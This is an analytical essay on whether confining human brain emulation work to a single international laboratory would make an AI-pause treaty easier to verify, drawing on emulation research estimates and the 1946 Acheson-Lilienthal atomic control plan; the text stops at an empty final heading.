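# A single international laboratory for human brain emulation: would it make the work easier to verify?

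## Human brain emulation and the proposal for a single laboratory

A human brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a human brain's wiring and activity closely enough to think and behave as a person would. Nobody is close to building one. The idea comes up in debates about a pause, meaning an international agreement to halt the development of more capable general AI. A few supporters of a pause would let emulation work continue during it, or even make emulation its purpose.

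Emulation needs large numbers of AI chips and many of the same specialists as AI research, so a signatory government could disguise forbidden AI research as emulation. One possible remedy is to put all permitted emulation work in a single laboratory, run by one international body and inspected by many countries. The main alternative is to license laboratories in several countries.

### What an emulation is, and how far the field has come

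*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. Both match the outputs of the original system, but a simulation may do so by any means, while an emulation does so through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

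Building a brain emulation takes three kinds of work. Researchers first record activity in a living brain, using electrodes or proteins that glow when a neuron fires. They then map the wiring by chemically preserving a dead brain, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick, imaging every slice and tracing each neuron through the stack. This destroys the brain. Finally, they write equations for the neurons and their connections, adjust the equations until the model's activity matches the recordings, and run the model on a computer, ideally connected to a simulated or robotic body.

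Recording brain activity lags furthest behind. Zanichelli and colleagues found no recording of an animal's whole brain at single-neuron resolution, whether "whole" means at least 95% of neurons, as on their website, or 90%, as in the full report. The closest attempts covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. These recordings lasted only minutes to hours, and most sampled activity more slowly than neurons fire.

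Complete wiring maps exist for the worm and the adult fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain imaged in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. In the report *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), project lead Schons puts the cost of mapping at about $100 per neuron in recent work on small animals, down from $16,500 for the first worm. The cost would have to fall to one cent per neuron for a human map to cost a billion dollars.

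In 2024, a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, the number in a human brain. The model simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of natural speed. But the group had extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the model matched the brain's size but not its detailed wiring.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, or perhaps 5,000 including related work in neuroscience, hardware and software. Schons expects the first human emulation by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He considers both estimates very uncertain, and says the cost could be ten times higher and the date 20 to 50 years later. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, assembled from many brains, rather than copies of a particular person with that person's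 memories.

### The disputed fly

In March 2026, researchers argued publicly about what counts as brain emulation. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced that his company, Eon Systems of San Francisco, had used the mapped wiring of a fly's brain to control a simulated body, with "91% behavior accuracy". The accompanying video showed the simulated fly walking, grooming and feeding, and millions of people saw the claim.

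The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains how the demonstration worked. An event in the virtual world, such as dust settling on the antennae, activated sensory neurons in the brain model. The model then ran for 15 milliseconds, passing activity through roughly 140,000 simplified neurons. Eon read the activity of a small, hand-picked set of output neurons and translated it into one of a few commands, such as "turn left" or "groom", which ready-made controllers in the body model carried out. Other researchers had already trained the body model to walk without connecting it to a brain map.

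Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) concluded that finishing a task is the wrong test of an emulation. The foundation, which works on how to validate emulations, wants the model's internal activity compared with a living fly's, circuit by circuit. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made a similar point by experiment. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained a network to translate between the two, using deep reinforcement learning, a standard AI method based on trial and reward. The simulated fly walked even though its nervous system was modelled on a worm's. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and an author of the 2025 field report, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

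The component that made the worm-brained fly walk was an ordinary trained AI network. This is awkward for anyone drafting a treaty, because something sold as an emulation may contain a good deal of machine learning, and a visitor watching the output could not tell how much. A project's name is not a reliable guide either. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project announced in November that would train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The project includes no neuron-by-neuron wiring, and under a pause it would look much more like AI training than like emulation.

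### Why anyone would wait for it

The argument for pausing AI development until emulation is ready comes mainly from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000 to hasten the arrival of AI smarter than humans, which turned around 2003 to making such AI safe. According to a strategy update by MIRI (2024), Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky both believe that humanity should not attempt alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) at its current level of ability. They think it should first make people smarter, for example through emulation, and leave alignment to them. Soares also argues that regulators would have trouble recognising when it had become safe to resume building AI, whereas emulation carries far lower risks and its criteria for success are "a lot clearer". Those criteria may be clearer than the ones for superintelligence,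 but the dispute over the fly suggests that they are not yet clear.

Many people who favour delaying superintelligence have no such plan. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay it until 2040. In their introduction to an interview about the proposal, Rodriguez and Cox describe a decade spent solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. If Schons's dates are right, that delay would end before the first human brain emulation existed.

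Sceptics doubt that emulation will matter at all. On present trends, they expect advanced AI to arrive first, possibly by decades. Emulation would then be an expensive way to get thinking done. If an emulation running at about human speed needs 20,000 AI chips, and each chip rents for $2 an hour, it would cost $40,000 an hour. The same chips could serve more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. Emulations might also be inaccurate. Most existing brain models cannot learn because they hold the strength of connections fixed. If researchers added learning but got its rules slightly wrong, the result might resemble the original person on a long course of some drug. Schons took up the subject hoping to make AI safer, but now writes that he is "less certain" of that benefit, given how fast AI is moving.

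The objections about timing and price assume that AI keeps advancing. If a pause on AI held, emulation would not face that competition, and the sceptics' remaining doubts would be about fidelity and whether the pause could last long enough. The second doubt is serious, because Schons's central guess implies a halt of more than twenty years, and his range extends to the 2090s. Any scheme for checking emulation work would have to last as long, through changes of government in every relevant country.

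### What the inspectors would have to do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what a pause led by the United States and China might restrict. The agreement would prohibit AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Nobody could keep AI chips with more than the combined capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The parties would also restrict research on better AI algorithms, and might later extend the restriction to other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

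Emulation conflicts with all of these limits except possibly those on training. Schons puts the requirement for a human-scale model at 20,000 graphics processors, more than a thousand times the 16-chip allowance if each counts as one H100. Much of the staff would come from machine learning, since neural networks now do most of the tracing of neurons through brain images. The ideas behind emulation and AI research also overlap. Zanichelli and colleagues list among the motives for emulation a path to AI systems "whose native architecture mirrors our own", and Schons wants to study the computational solutions that evolution produced so that engineers can use them elsewhere. An emulation programme could therefore lead to a better AI design even if it never completed an emulation.

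Verification involves two jobs. Inspectors have to check declared sites for diversion, the use of people, data, equipment or results for a prohibited purpose. Somebody also has to find clandestine sites, undeclared places where restricted work is done in secret. Scher and colleagues' scheme for chips includes both jobs. Inspectors with physical access to the chips in monitored facilities would check how they are used, while intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would look for hidden chips using evidence from supply chains, power consumption and whistleblowers.

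A single laboratory would make diversion easier to detect, because inspectors would have one computer to watch and one staff to interview, and could live nearby. But they would learn nothing directly about a clandestine site on another continent. Concentrating the work could help with such sites only through a closed list, a rule that human emulation is lawful only at named sites. Any unlisted site would then be a violation in itself, and an agency that found one would not have to prove what its owners meant to do with it.

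A closed list could include one laboratory or a dozen licensed ones, so the rule alone does not justify a single site. The argument for a single site would have to be that a very short list makes unauthorized work easier to notice, for instance because nearly every qualified person works in one known place. This is conceivable in a field of fewer than 500 people. Ordinary neuroscience laboratories would complicate detection, however, because they own many of the same microscopes and would continue to use them.

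### One site, one operator, or several licences

Human brain emulation could be organized in three ways. With a single laboratory, all permitted work takes place at one site under one international body. With a single operator, an international body also has the exclusive right to do the work, but it may divide the work among several sites, for example by scanning tissue in one country and running models in another. With licensed laboratories, separate national or private institutions do the work, and each is approved, declared and inspected under common rules.

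People often confuse a single site with a single operator that runs several sites. An operator with five sites can close one if the host state (the country where the site stands) tries to seize it, and continue work at the other four. But it also has five perimeters to guard and constant data traffic between them. Unlike either of these arrangements, licensing would allow rival teams to check each other's results, but it would also create more places where a government might pressure its own scientists. Under any arrangement, the parties would need to decide where human emulation begins. The methods come from work on worms, fish and flies, with mice next, and a treaty that moved all of that work into one building would take in a fair part of neuroscience.

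Advocates of a joint project tend to cite either CERN or the Manhattan Project as a precedent. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is funded and governed jointly by its member states, and its scientists publish their findings. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, was secret and run by a single state. A laboratory meant to reassure suspicious governments could not follow that model, because outsiders would have no way to check it. It could not simply copy CERN either, because some findings about the brain might help a clandestine AI project, and free publication would make them available to it. The proposal therefore requires international ownership with a degree of secrecy, a combination found in neither precedent.

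Some proposals within the field also call for large projects, but for reasons of cost and efficiency rather than verification. A summary published with the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) sorts possible projects by budget. At $10 billion and above, it envisages a "Human Genome / CERN-scale coalition" of governments, philanthropists and industry for human emulation, a decade or more from now. Schons sketches a "Brain Fab" that would bring imaging, recording, animal housing and computing into one facility. The comparison with the Human Genome Project does not imply a single site, since that project divided its sequencing among centres in several countries. Still, the proposals suggest that cost might push human emulation towards a few large facilities regardless of what diplomats decided.

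No state or group of states has built an international emulation laboratory, so the evidence has to come from other fields in which governments concentrated dangerous or expensive work, or planned to, such as atomic energy, chemical weapons, smallpox and particle physics. Four questions apply to each case.

- Did concentration make verification easier, and if so, did it help to detect diversion at the declared site, to find clandestine sites, or both?
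- What did it do to the danger from insiders who could carry secrets away, and from a host state that could take the place over?
- Did the science lose diversity or speed when fewer teams worked on it?
- Did concentration make capture more likely, that is, control of the project or its results by one state, faction or group against the purpose for which its founders set it up?

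## What inspectors could see at each stage of emulation work

Some parts of emulation work would fill a factory, while others need only a few people and an ordinary computer. A single laboratory would therefore simplify inspection much more at some stages than at others. The most detailed estimates of the work's size date from 2026 and come from sceptics of emulation. They are rough, and several assume equipment that nobody has built yet.

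### Preserving and scanning the brain

The work begins with preserving a dead human brain in a chemical fixative. Hospitals and brain banks do this routinely with a few staff and ordinary equipment, so an observer outside the building would notice nothing. Inspectors could track this stage only through records of donated brains.

Scanning is far harder to hide. Wiring maps are usually made with electron microscopes, and twenty of the best would need about four years to scan a mouse brain. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so scanning one would take some 190,000 machine-years and cost around $100 billion.

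A cheaper method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a gel that swells it 16 to 24 times in each direction, so that light microscopes can resolve the connections between neurons. The best current version images a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that pace, one microscope would need 900,000 years to image a human brain. Other light microscopes collect data 56 times faster, but their images are not sharp enough. If engineers could combine that speed with the sharpness of the current version, about 16,000 microscopes could scan a human brain in a year. The project would employ 1,500 to 4,000 people at its peak, a third to a half of them building the microscopes.

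The chemistry would take little room. Technicians would cut the brain into 1.2 million cubes, each a millimetre across, and about 6,500 would be in the gel baths at any time. Even after swelling sixteenfold in each dimension, those cubes would come to less than 30 litres. The 16,000 microscopes, at four square metres each, would cover 64,000 square metres, or about nine football pitches. Buying that many would also stand out, since by the same estimate manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. A state could build its own, but would then need lasers and cameras in the same numbers.

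However, a project could use fewer microscopes for longer. A thousand microscopes would finish the 16,000 microscope-years of work in 16 years, and a pause long enough for emulation to succeed would allow that much time.

Scanning animal brains takes far fewer instruments. Seven of the same instruments could scan a mouse brain in a year, and an ordinary laboratory could scan a fly's brain. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Davi Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images used to make the fruit fly map, and Bock now wants to apply the technique across biology.

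### Tracing the wiring

Software then follows each neuron through the images. Google Research uses neural networks that start from a single pixel and find all the others belonging to the same cell. People correct the mistakes, which took experts more than three and a half hours per neuron in the largest sample of human brain. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 150 million people a year. A human-brain project would have to automate nearly all of the correction, and its footprint would then be mostly chips and storage. The raw images would come to about 10²¹ bytes. Even after hundredfold compression, they would fill about 330,000 hard drives of 30 terabytes each.

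Inspectors could see a storage hall of that size, but they might not see the staff. Since 2019, a scattered community of scientists and proofreaders has used FlyWire, an online platform, to correct a map of a fly's brain that now covers 139,255 neurons. Inspectors visiting a laboratory would not meet people who work remotely like this.

Tracing also gives a laboratory a legitimate reason to train neural networks. The draft pause agreement by Scher and colleagues allows AI research for specific applications, and tracing software would probably qualify. For any training run above 10²² operations, the operator would still have to disclose all the code and data and then get approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The inspectors would have to recognise a general-purpose AI method in neuron-tracing software.

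### Finding the rules

A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how they respond to signals or how their connections change. Scientists have known the equations for the fast electrical signals for decades. They know much less about the slower changes that learning depends on, in which connections strengthen, weaken, form and disappear over minutes to weeks.

One way to find the rules is to grow neurons from stem cells for one to three months, stimulate them, fix them and record what has changed. A million such measurements would take about 60 microscopes and $100 million, while a hundred million would take 6,000 microscopes and $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are needed. If a million is enough, the site would look much like a drug-screening laboratory.

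The alternative is to simulate the molecules inside a connection, which takes 10,000 to a million H100-hours for each simulated measurement. One measurement would take between a month and seven years on 16 chips, so a large programme of this kind would need a monitored data centre.

Researchers can also record from living animals. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* describes a team that recorded 76,000 cells in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched video clips, then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording at this resolution to stay limited in larger brains for the foreseeable future. They recommend using worms, zebrafish and flies to find out which biological details matter. Much of the search for the rules will therefore take place in animals and cell cultures. A treaty that confined only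 human emulation to a single laboratory would leave most of this stage outside that laboratory.

### Running the model

A moderately detailed model of the human brain has 170 trillion connections. If a computer updated each of them 10,000 times a second, it would need 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which would take about 200,000 H100 chips. Most of those updates would change nothing, because neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second. A program that updates a connection only when a signal arrives needs far less arithmetic.

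Memory then becomes the limit. The computer has to hold the current state of every connection, which takes 3 to 5 petabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the computer would need 37,500 to 62,500 chips. The sceptics give a lower range of 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents for one emulation in real time, because they assume that engineers can store the numbers less precisely and, for all but the top of the range, delete the weakest connections. Nobody has shown that a realistic brain model still works after such deletions.

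One emulation would need between 10,000 and 40,000 chips. The central estimate of 20,000 is 1,250 times the draft agreement's 16-chip limit for unmonitored sites. At about 700 watts each, they would draw 14 megawatts, not counting cooling. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a hidden data centre of 10,000 chips. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

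The same computer would also be the laboratory's most tempting target for misuse. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach their training limit of 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 20,000 would reach it in about 14 hours. Monthly visits could miss a run that short, so inspectors would have to monitor the chips continuously.

### What the draft agreement offers inspectors

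The draft agreement already includes much of what inspectors would need. Governments would declare every cluster above the limit within 120 days, update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inside the facilities, inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras and sensors for power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what they ran, and inspectors could rerun some of it to check.

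One proposed safeguard, having inspectors install slow connections between chips, suits emulation badly. Training an AI system requires much more traffic between chips than running a finished one, so slow connections could prevent training while still letting finished systems run. They might also stop an emulation, because its chips must synchronise every tenth of a millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues name the links between chips as one of the two main hardware bottlenecks for mammal-sized models.

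A restriction on the chips looks more promising. AI training relies on special circuits for multiplying large matrices, and brain simulation cannot use those circuits. A laboratory could run its emulations on processors without them and keep a smaller, closely watched set of AI chips for tracing. 20,000 H100s would reach the training limit in 14 hours with their matrix circuits, but would need nine days or more with only their general-purpose circuits, which would give inspectors time to notice.

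To monitor researchers, Scher and colleagues propose interviews, employment tracking and resident auditors in "projects difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research", a description that fits an emulation laboratory. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so a register of those people and the few hundred emulation specialists would be manageable.

Verification would be weaker for hidden sites. A government would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council that orders these visits acts by consensus and would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

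### Where the work drops out of sight

These methods work best against large clusters of chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that developing a different kind of machine intelligence might involve only a few researchers and common hardware. The same is true of theoretical work on how the brain learns. Small-animal models are almost as hard to detect, since a single graphics processor can simulate an insect's whole nervous system. A group could therefore work on flies indefinitely without coming near the agreement's 16-chip limit, which MIRI's *Summary* compares to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

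Finished data would also be hard to track. The completed fly map is open to anyone (Rivera, 2024, *Researchers Create First Adult Fruit Fly Brain Connectome*). A human wiring map would be much larger, but once software had reduced the images to a list of neurons and connections, it would take up a few petabytes and fit on a few hundred hard drives at most, so a state that supervised every microscope in the world could still miss the theft of a copy.

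The hardware needed to run an emulation may shrink as well. Better compression would reduce the memory required, and an emulation that ran slower than life would need fewer operations per second. This is harder to police because the treaty measures operations per second and ignores memory, which is what limits an emulation. A rule written for emulation would have to count memory too. For now, the hardware needed is still large. Even the Fudan group's slow, simplified model needed 14,000 graphics processors.

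### Does partial emulation speed up AI?

Some critics of emulation argue that the stages that are hardest for inspectors to see are also the most dangerous.

The critics say brain science advances piecemeal, so a project will have partial results long before it succeeds, such as an accurate model of a patch of cortex or a rule by which neurons learn. AI developers could build these into their own systems. The hoped-for safety benefit, a mind with human values, requires a nearly complete emulation. A project that stalls halfway, as most ambitious projects do, would then have advanced AI without improving safety. Machine learning makes this worse, because modellers who train a network to replace a part of the brain they could not measure may add ability without making the result any more human.

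Keeping the work secret for several decades, until it was finished, would be difficult. A project also could not simply copy a brain without understanding it, because it would have to test its methods on small pieces first, and a method that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex.

At least one company, the start-up Flourish, is already looking for such results. It reportedly raised $500 million in a round backed by Jeff Bezos (Deutscher, 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, which summarises a Wired report, describes Flourish's long-term aim as AI that runs on a tiny fraction of today's computing power. Success during a pause would be especially damaging, because a dangerous system might then fit under the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues accept that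 their agreement would not withstand such a new approach. They list wiring maps and brain-inspired AI among the fields they might restrict later.

The contrary estimate is that $100 million spent on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. Neuroscience contributes perhaps 3% of progress in AI, and $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.2% of a year, or a little under a day, with a range from a few hours to four days. The 3% comes partly from a review of the main advances in deep learning. Neuroscience was a direct source for only two of them, the artificial neural network of 1958 and the convolutional network of 1989. Neuroscience contributed nothing meaningful to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

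The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The critics expect neuroscience to contribute more to AI once a project comes close to succeeding. They do not claim that it has contributed much so far, so an average over past decades cannot show whether they are right. The estimate does allow for a breakthrough. A 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea worth five years of progress would raise its contribution from 3% to 10%. The effect also depends on the size of the programme. If it scales in proportion to spending, a $10 billion programme would bring AI forward by eleven weeks.

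The estimate also assumes an AI industry that spends $100 billion to $200 billion a year on its own research. A pause would shut down much of that research, and the brain would become one of the few legal sources of new ideas about intelligence. The figure of a day per $100 million is a good reason not to worry about today's modest grants, but it is weak evidence about a large programme during a pause.

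Some researchers who share the critics' fear of AI would treat the stages differently and support mapping the wiring of whole brains. They think small laboratories already study how the cortex learns closely, so a complete map would add little to that knowledge. They expect it to reveal more about the deeper regions behind innate drives such as compassion. Biologists now work out about ten of the several thousand cell groups in those regions each year, and the researchers hope faster progress would help engineers give AI better motives.

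### Which stages need control

If the critics are right, controls have to cover the search for the brain's learning rules, including work on animals, and probably what scientists may publish about it. A single laboratory for human emulation would then guard the scanners and the computer while the more dangerous research went on elsewhere. If the low estimate holds during a pause, the main danger is that someone uses the chips for ordinary AI training, so inspectors could monitor the computers and not the biology. Supporters of wiring maps would restrict only research into learning and keep scanning and tracing open. On any of these views, the computer that runs the emulation needs constant monitoring, whether one laboratory owns it or several do.

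| Stage | Main needs | Visibility from outside | Danger if diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving tissue | A donated brain, fixative, a few staff | Very low | Very low |
| Scanning a human brain | About 16,000 microscope-years; 1,500 to 4,000 workers for a one-year scan | High in a one-year project, lower if spread over decades | Low, since microscopes cannot train AI |
| Tracing the wiring | AI chips, about 10 exabytes of storage, tracing software | High for the storage, low for the staff | Moderate, as cover for training neural networks |
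| Finding the rules | Cell cultures and animals; from a few dozen microscopes to thousands | Low, unless the work needs tens of millions of measurements | Disputed: slight on the low estimate, the highest of all on the critics' view |
| Modelling small animals | One chip to a small cluster | Very low | Disputed, for the same reason |
| Running a human emulation | 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents | High at full speed, lower with compression or slower running | High: 20,000 chips could pass the training limit in about 14 hours |

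## The 1946 plan for an international atomic authority

The idea that a single international body could make a dangerous technology easier to police goes back at least to early 1946. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and the new United Nations had just created a commission to work out how to control them. To prepare the American position, the State Department brought in five consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public power agency. They included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

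*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), written in seven weeks, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would take the most dangerous work out of national hands. It is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after David Lilienthal, who co-wrote it, and Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee above him. No government put the plan into effect, so there is no record of how it would have worked. But the report explains step by step why one operator should be easier to verify than many, and later events provide evidence about several of those steps.

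### What the Authority would have run

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the Authority own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world. The Authority would run the mines, the refineries, the plants that separated uranium-235 (the rare form of uranium that works in a bomb) and the large reactors that made plutonium, which also works in a bomb. It would also be the only body to study atomic explosives.

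Nations and companies would keep the rest. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, build small research reactors and eventually run power stations, all under licence and with fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants expected about half of all atomic power to be open to national or private operators. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warned that a complete international monopoly would be "hard to live under". The consultants also hoped that contact with outside experts would protect the Authority from "bureaucratic inbreeding".

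### Why they gave up on inspecting national programmes

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system under which countries would keep their own atomic industries, promise not to make bombs and admit inspectors. But most of the steps toward a power station are much the same as the steps toward a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge what a plant's owners meant to do with a product they were allowed to make.

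Inspection would also be an enormous job. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single uranium separation plant. They would have to question employees of every rank, keep track of where scientists and probably students worked, and look into industrial secrets, which the consultants thought Americans would resent as much as anyone. The consultants also expected suspicion to reinforce itself, since a country that feared its neighbour was cheating would have a reason to start its own secret programme. They concluded that such a system would contain the conditions for its own destruction from the start.

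Inspected national programmes have proved a good deal more durable than the consultants predicted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 leaves reactors and separation plants in national hands, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects them. Goldschmidt reports in *A forerunner of the NPT?* that 127 countries without nuclear weapons had joined by February 1986. He had advised the French delegation to the UN commission in the 1940s and had helped to reject a similar scheme as inadequate, and he still thought international management was better than periodic inspection. The number of members does not prove that inspectors catch cheats. The treaty also lets the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, so it never had to contain the great-power rivalry that worried the consultants most.

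Emulation would pose an acute form of the difficulty the 1946 plan faced, which is that permitted and forbidden uses look alike. The same computer could run an emulation or train a forbidden AI system, and a laboratory would have a lawful reason to train neural networks, because they are used to trace neurons. Putting that computer in an international laboratory would change who had a motive to cheat and who designed the building, but the two uses would still look as similar as before.

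The consultants cared a great deal about the design. An operator responsible for both output and safety could leave an ore deposit alone because it was hard to audit, or choose the separation method that was easiest to watch. Similarly, an emulation laboratory could buy processors that are poor at AI training. But a licensing body can require such choices too. For licensed power reactors, the consultants themselves suggested fixed iron or lead parts and no provision for inserting uranium. Licensed emulation laboratories could face equally strict rules about their chips.

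### Outlawing the operation, whatever the motive

The consultants avoided the problem of intentions by changing what counted as a violation, so that it would be "not the motive but the operation which is illegal". If only the Authority may mine uranium, a mine opened by anyone else breaks the treaty as soon as it opens, whatever the ore is for. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls such a mine a "red light". The same would apply to an unauthorised reactor or a national stockpile of thorium.

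The reasoning is sound, but it supports a closed list of permitted sites of any length, not only a single site. The draft pause agreement already applies this rule to chips. A cluster above its limit is a violation anywhere outside a monitored facility, however many such facilities exist. The consultants expected the Authority to run mines and plants in many countries and did not think this would weaken the signal.

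A very short list of licensed laboratories has a practical advantage. Twenty laboratories in twenty countries would give twenty governments a legitimate reason to order thousands of microscopes and train people to use them. An intelligence agency that noticed a large order would then have to find out whether the instruments had gone to the licensed laboratory or to a hidden one. With a single laboratory, only the host state would have that reason, although ordinary neuroscience would still explain smaller orders elsewhere. Much of this advantage would disappear if every licensed laboratory had to account for each microscope and chip.

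The rule also needs an operation that outsiders can recognise. A uranium mine is close to ideal, but negotiators had trouble even with mines. Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan* that one member of the American delegation objected that some countries produced uranium as a by-product of mining that mattered to their economies, and would never accept international ownership. Mining executives also lobbied against it. The official American proposal eventually gave the Authority "dominion" over raw materials, a vaguer word chosen to allow private mines.

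For emulation, the line between restricted and permitted work would divide neuroscience, because the same microscope can image mouse cortex and human cortex. A treaty would need a threshold, perhaps a volume of human tissue scanned or a number of neurons simulated, and a careful cheat would stay just below it at each of several sites.

The consultants came close to drawing the line between safe and dangerous work in the wrong place, which could have undone the whole scheme. They would have left power reactors under national control because they believed that technicians could "denature" the fuel by adding something that made it useless for bombs but still good for power. They thought that removing the additive would take a large and conspicuous effort, though they admitted that new discoveries might change this. Wu found that after 25 years nobody had demonstrated denaturing in practice,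 and *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) states that it is not technically possible. Much of the work that the plan classed as safe would therefore have been dangerous.

A treaty that confined human emulation to one laboratory and left animal work alone would rest on a similar assumption, that nobody could learn enough from mice and flies to build a better AI. The critics who consider the brain's learning rules the field's most dangerous product would expect that assumption to prove false.

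### Could a secret programme stay hidden?

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that a bomb programme large enough to matter would involve so many difficult undertakings, from mining onwards, that it "should be impossible to hide". Another chapter, however, allowed that even a vast effort might be concealed, and claimed only that countermeasures could reduce the danger. The report also recognised that technology might make the task smaller. The separation plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were gigantic and probably always would be, but this was "not a law of nature".

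The Soviet Union soon provided a rough test. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* says Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945. Goldschmidt writes that the first Soviet reactor started on Christmas Eve 1946, six days before the UN commission voted on the American plan, and that the diplomats and scientists there did not know. Zaidi and Dafoe report that the first Soviet bomb test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Two senior science advisers had estimated in 1945 that the Soviets would need three to four years. But as late as 1972, Wu, writing for Congress, dated the first reactor about a year too late.

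So one of the largest industrial projects in the world stayed mostly hidden for four years. In the consultants' defence, no foreign geologist or engineer was allowed near it, whereas their plan would have sent both into every country. Their claim therefore depends on access as well as size. So does the estimate that intelligence agencies could probably find a hidden data centre of 10,000 chips. Nobody has tested that estimate on a closed country determined to hide one.

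The claim also depended on the properties of uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explained that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Anyone who controlled the supply would therefore control every later stage of production. Uranium occurs in high concentrations only under special geological conditions, and in 1946 it had few commercial uses. The report said the problem would have been "vastly more difficult" if clay or iron could have been used instead. Prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it, which made it harder to control than the consultants had hoped.

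AI chips are the closest equivalent to uranium in brain emulation, but they are a weaker choke point. They have many lawful uses, and better software could reduce the number an emulation needs, whereas a bomb cannot be made without uranium or plutonium. Microscopes are weaker still, because a project could use fewer of them by taking longer, and a thief could copy a finished wiring map.

The search for the brain's learning rules uses cell cultures, laboratory animals and instruments that any good university owns. These inputs are much closer to the consultants' clay, and concentrating human emulation in one place would not make them scarce. Where an input is scarce, as chips are, a register of who holds it would be just as useful with ten licensed laboratories as with one.

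### Inspectors who also do the work

The consultants' last argument was about staffing. They thought an agency that only policed the field would soon fall behind it and fail to recognise new ways of cheating, because its inspectors would not know the principles behind them. Good scientists would not want the job either. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined "prohibition squads" to enforce the American ban on alcohol. An agency that also built reactors could attract the sort of people who were then joining the airlines.

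They therefore wanted the same staff to develop the technology and watch over it. An engineer from the Authority would visit a licensed power station mainly to help run it, and would notice in passing if anything was wrong. The Authority would even do research on bombs, so it would be the first to learn of any discovery that changed which work was safe and which was dangerous.

This argument convinced people who rejected the rest of the plan. The Soviet Union's own scheme of June 1947 left every plant in national hands, but it still gave the international inspectorate laboratories and a role in research on peaceful uses, to keep up with the field and train skilled staff. Inspectors evidently need to practise the science, but they do not need a monopoly on it. Wu adds that the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency were specialists in the control of nuclear materials, not the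 researcher-inspectors of the 1946 plan. The agency could therefore function without researcher-inspectors, although it might have noticed more with them.

The case for expert inspectors is strong in emulation, because distinguishing a neuron-tracing program from a general AI method takes someone who has written one or the other. Such people would be hard to find in so small a field. A single laboratory would want to hire most of the good ones, so its inspectors would be colleagues, former colleagues or people with no recent experience. Licensed laboratories could lend staff to inspect one another, which would give the inspectors some independence from the people they were checking.

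Combining the two jobs also raises the question of who checks the Authority. The consultants proposed that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, oversee it much as congressional committees examine American government agencies. That seems like weak oversight for an organisation with sole charge of research on atomic weapons. An emulation body that studied how brain research might improve AI, to learn what to forbid, would likewise produce the knowledge the treaty was meant to contain.

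### One operator, many sites

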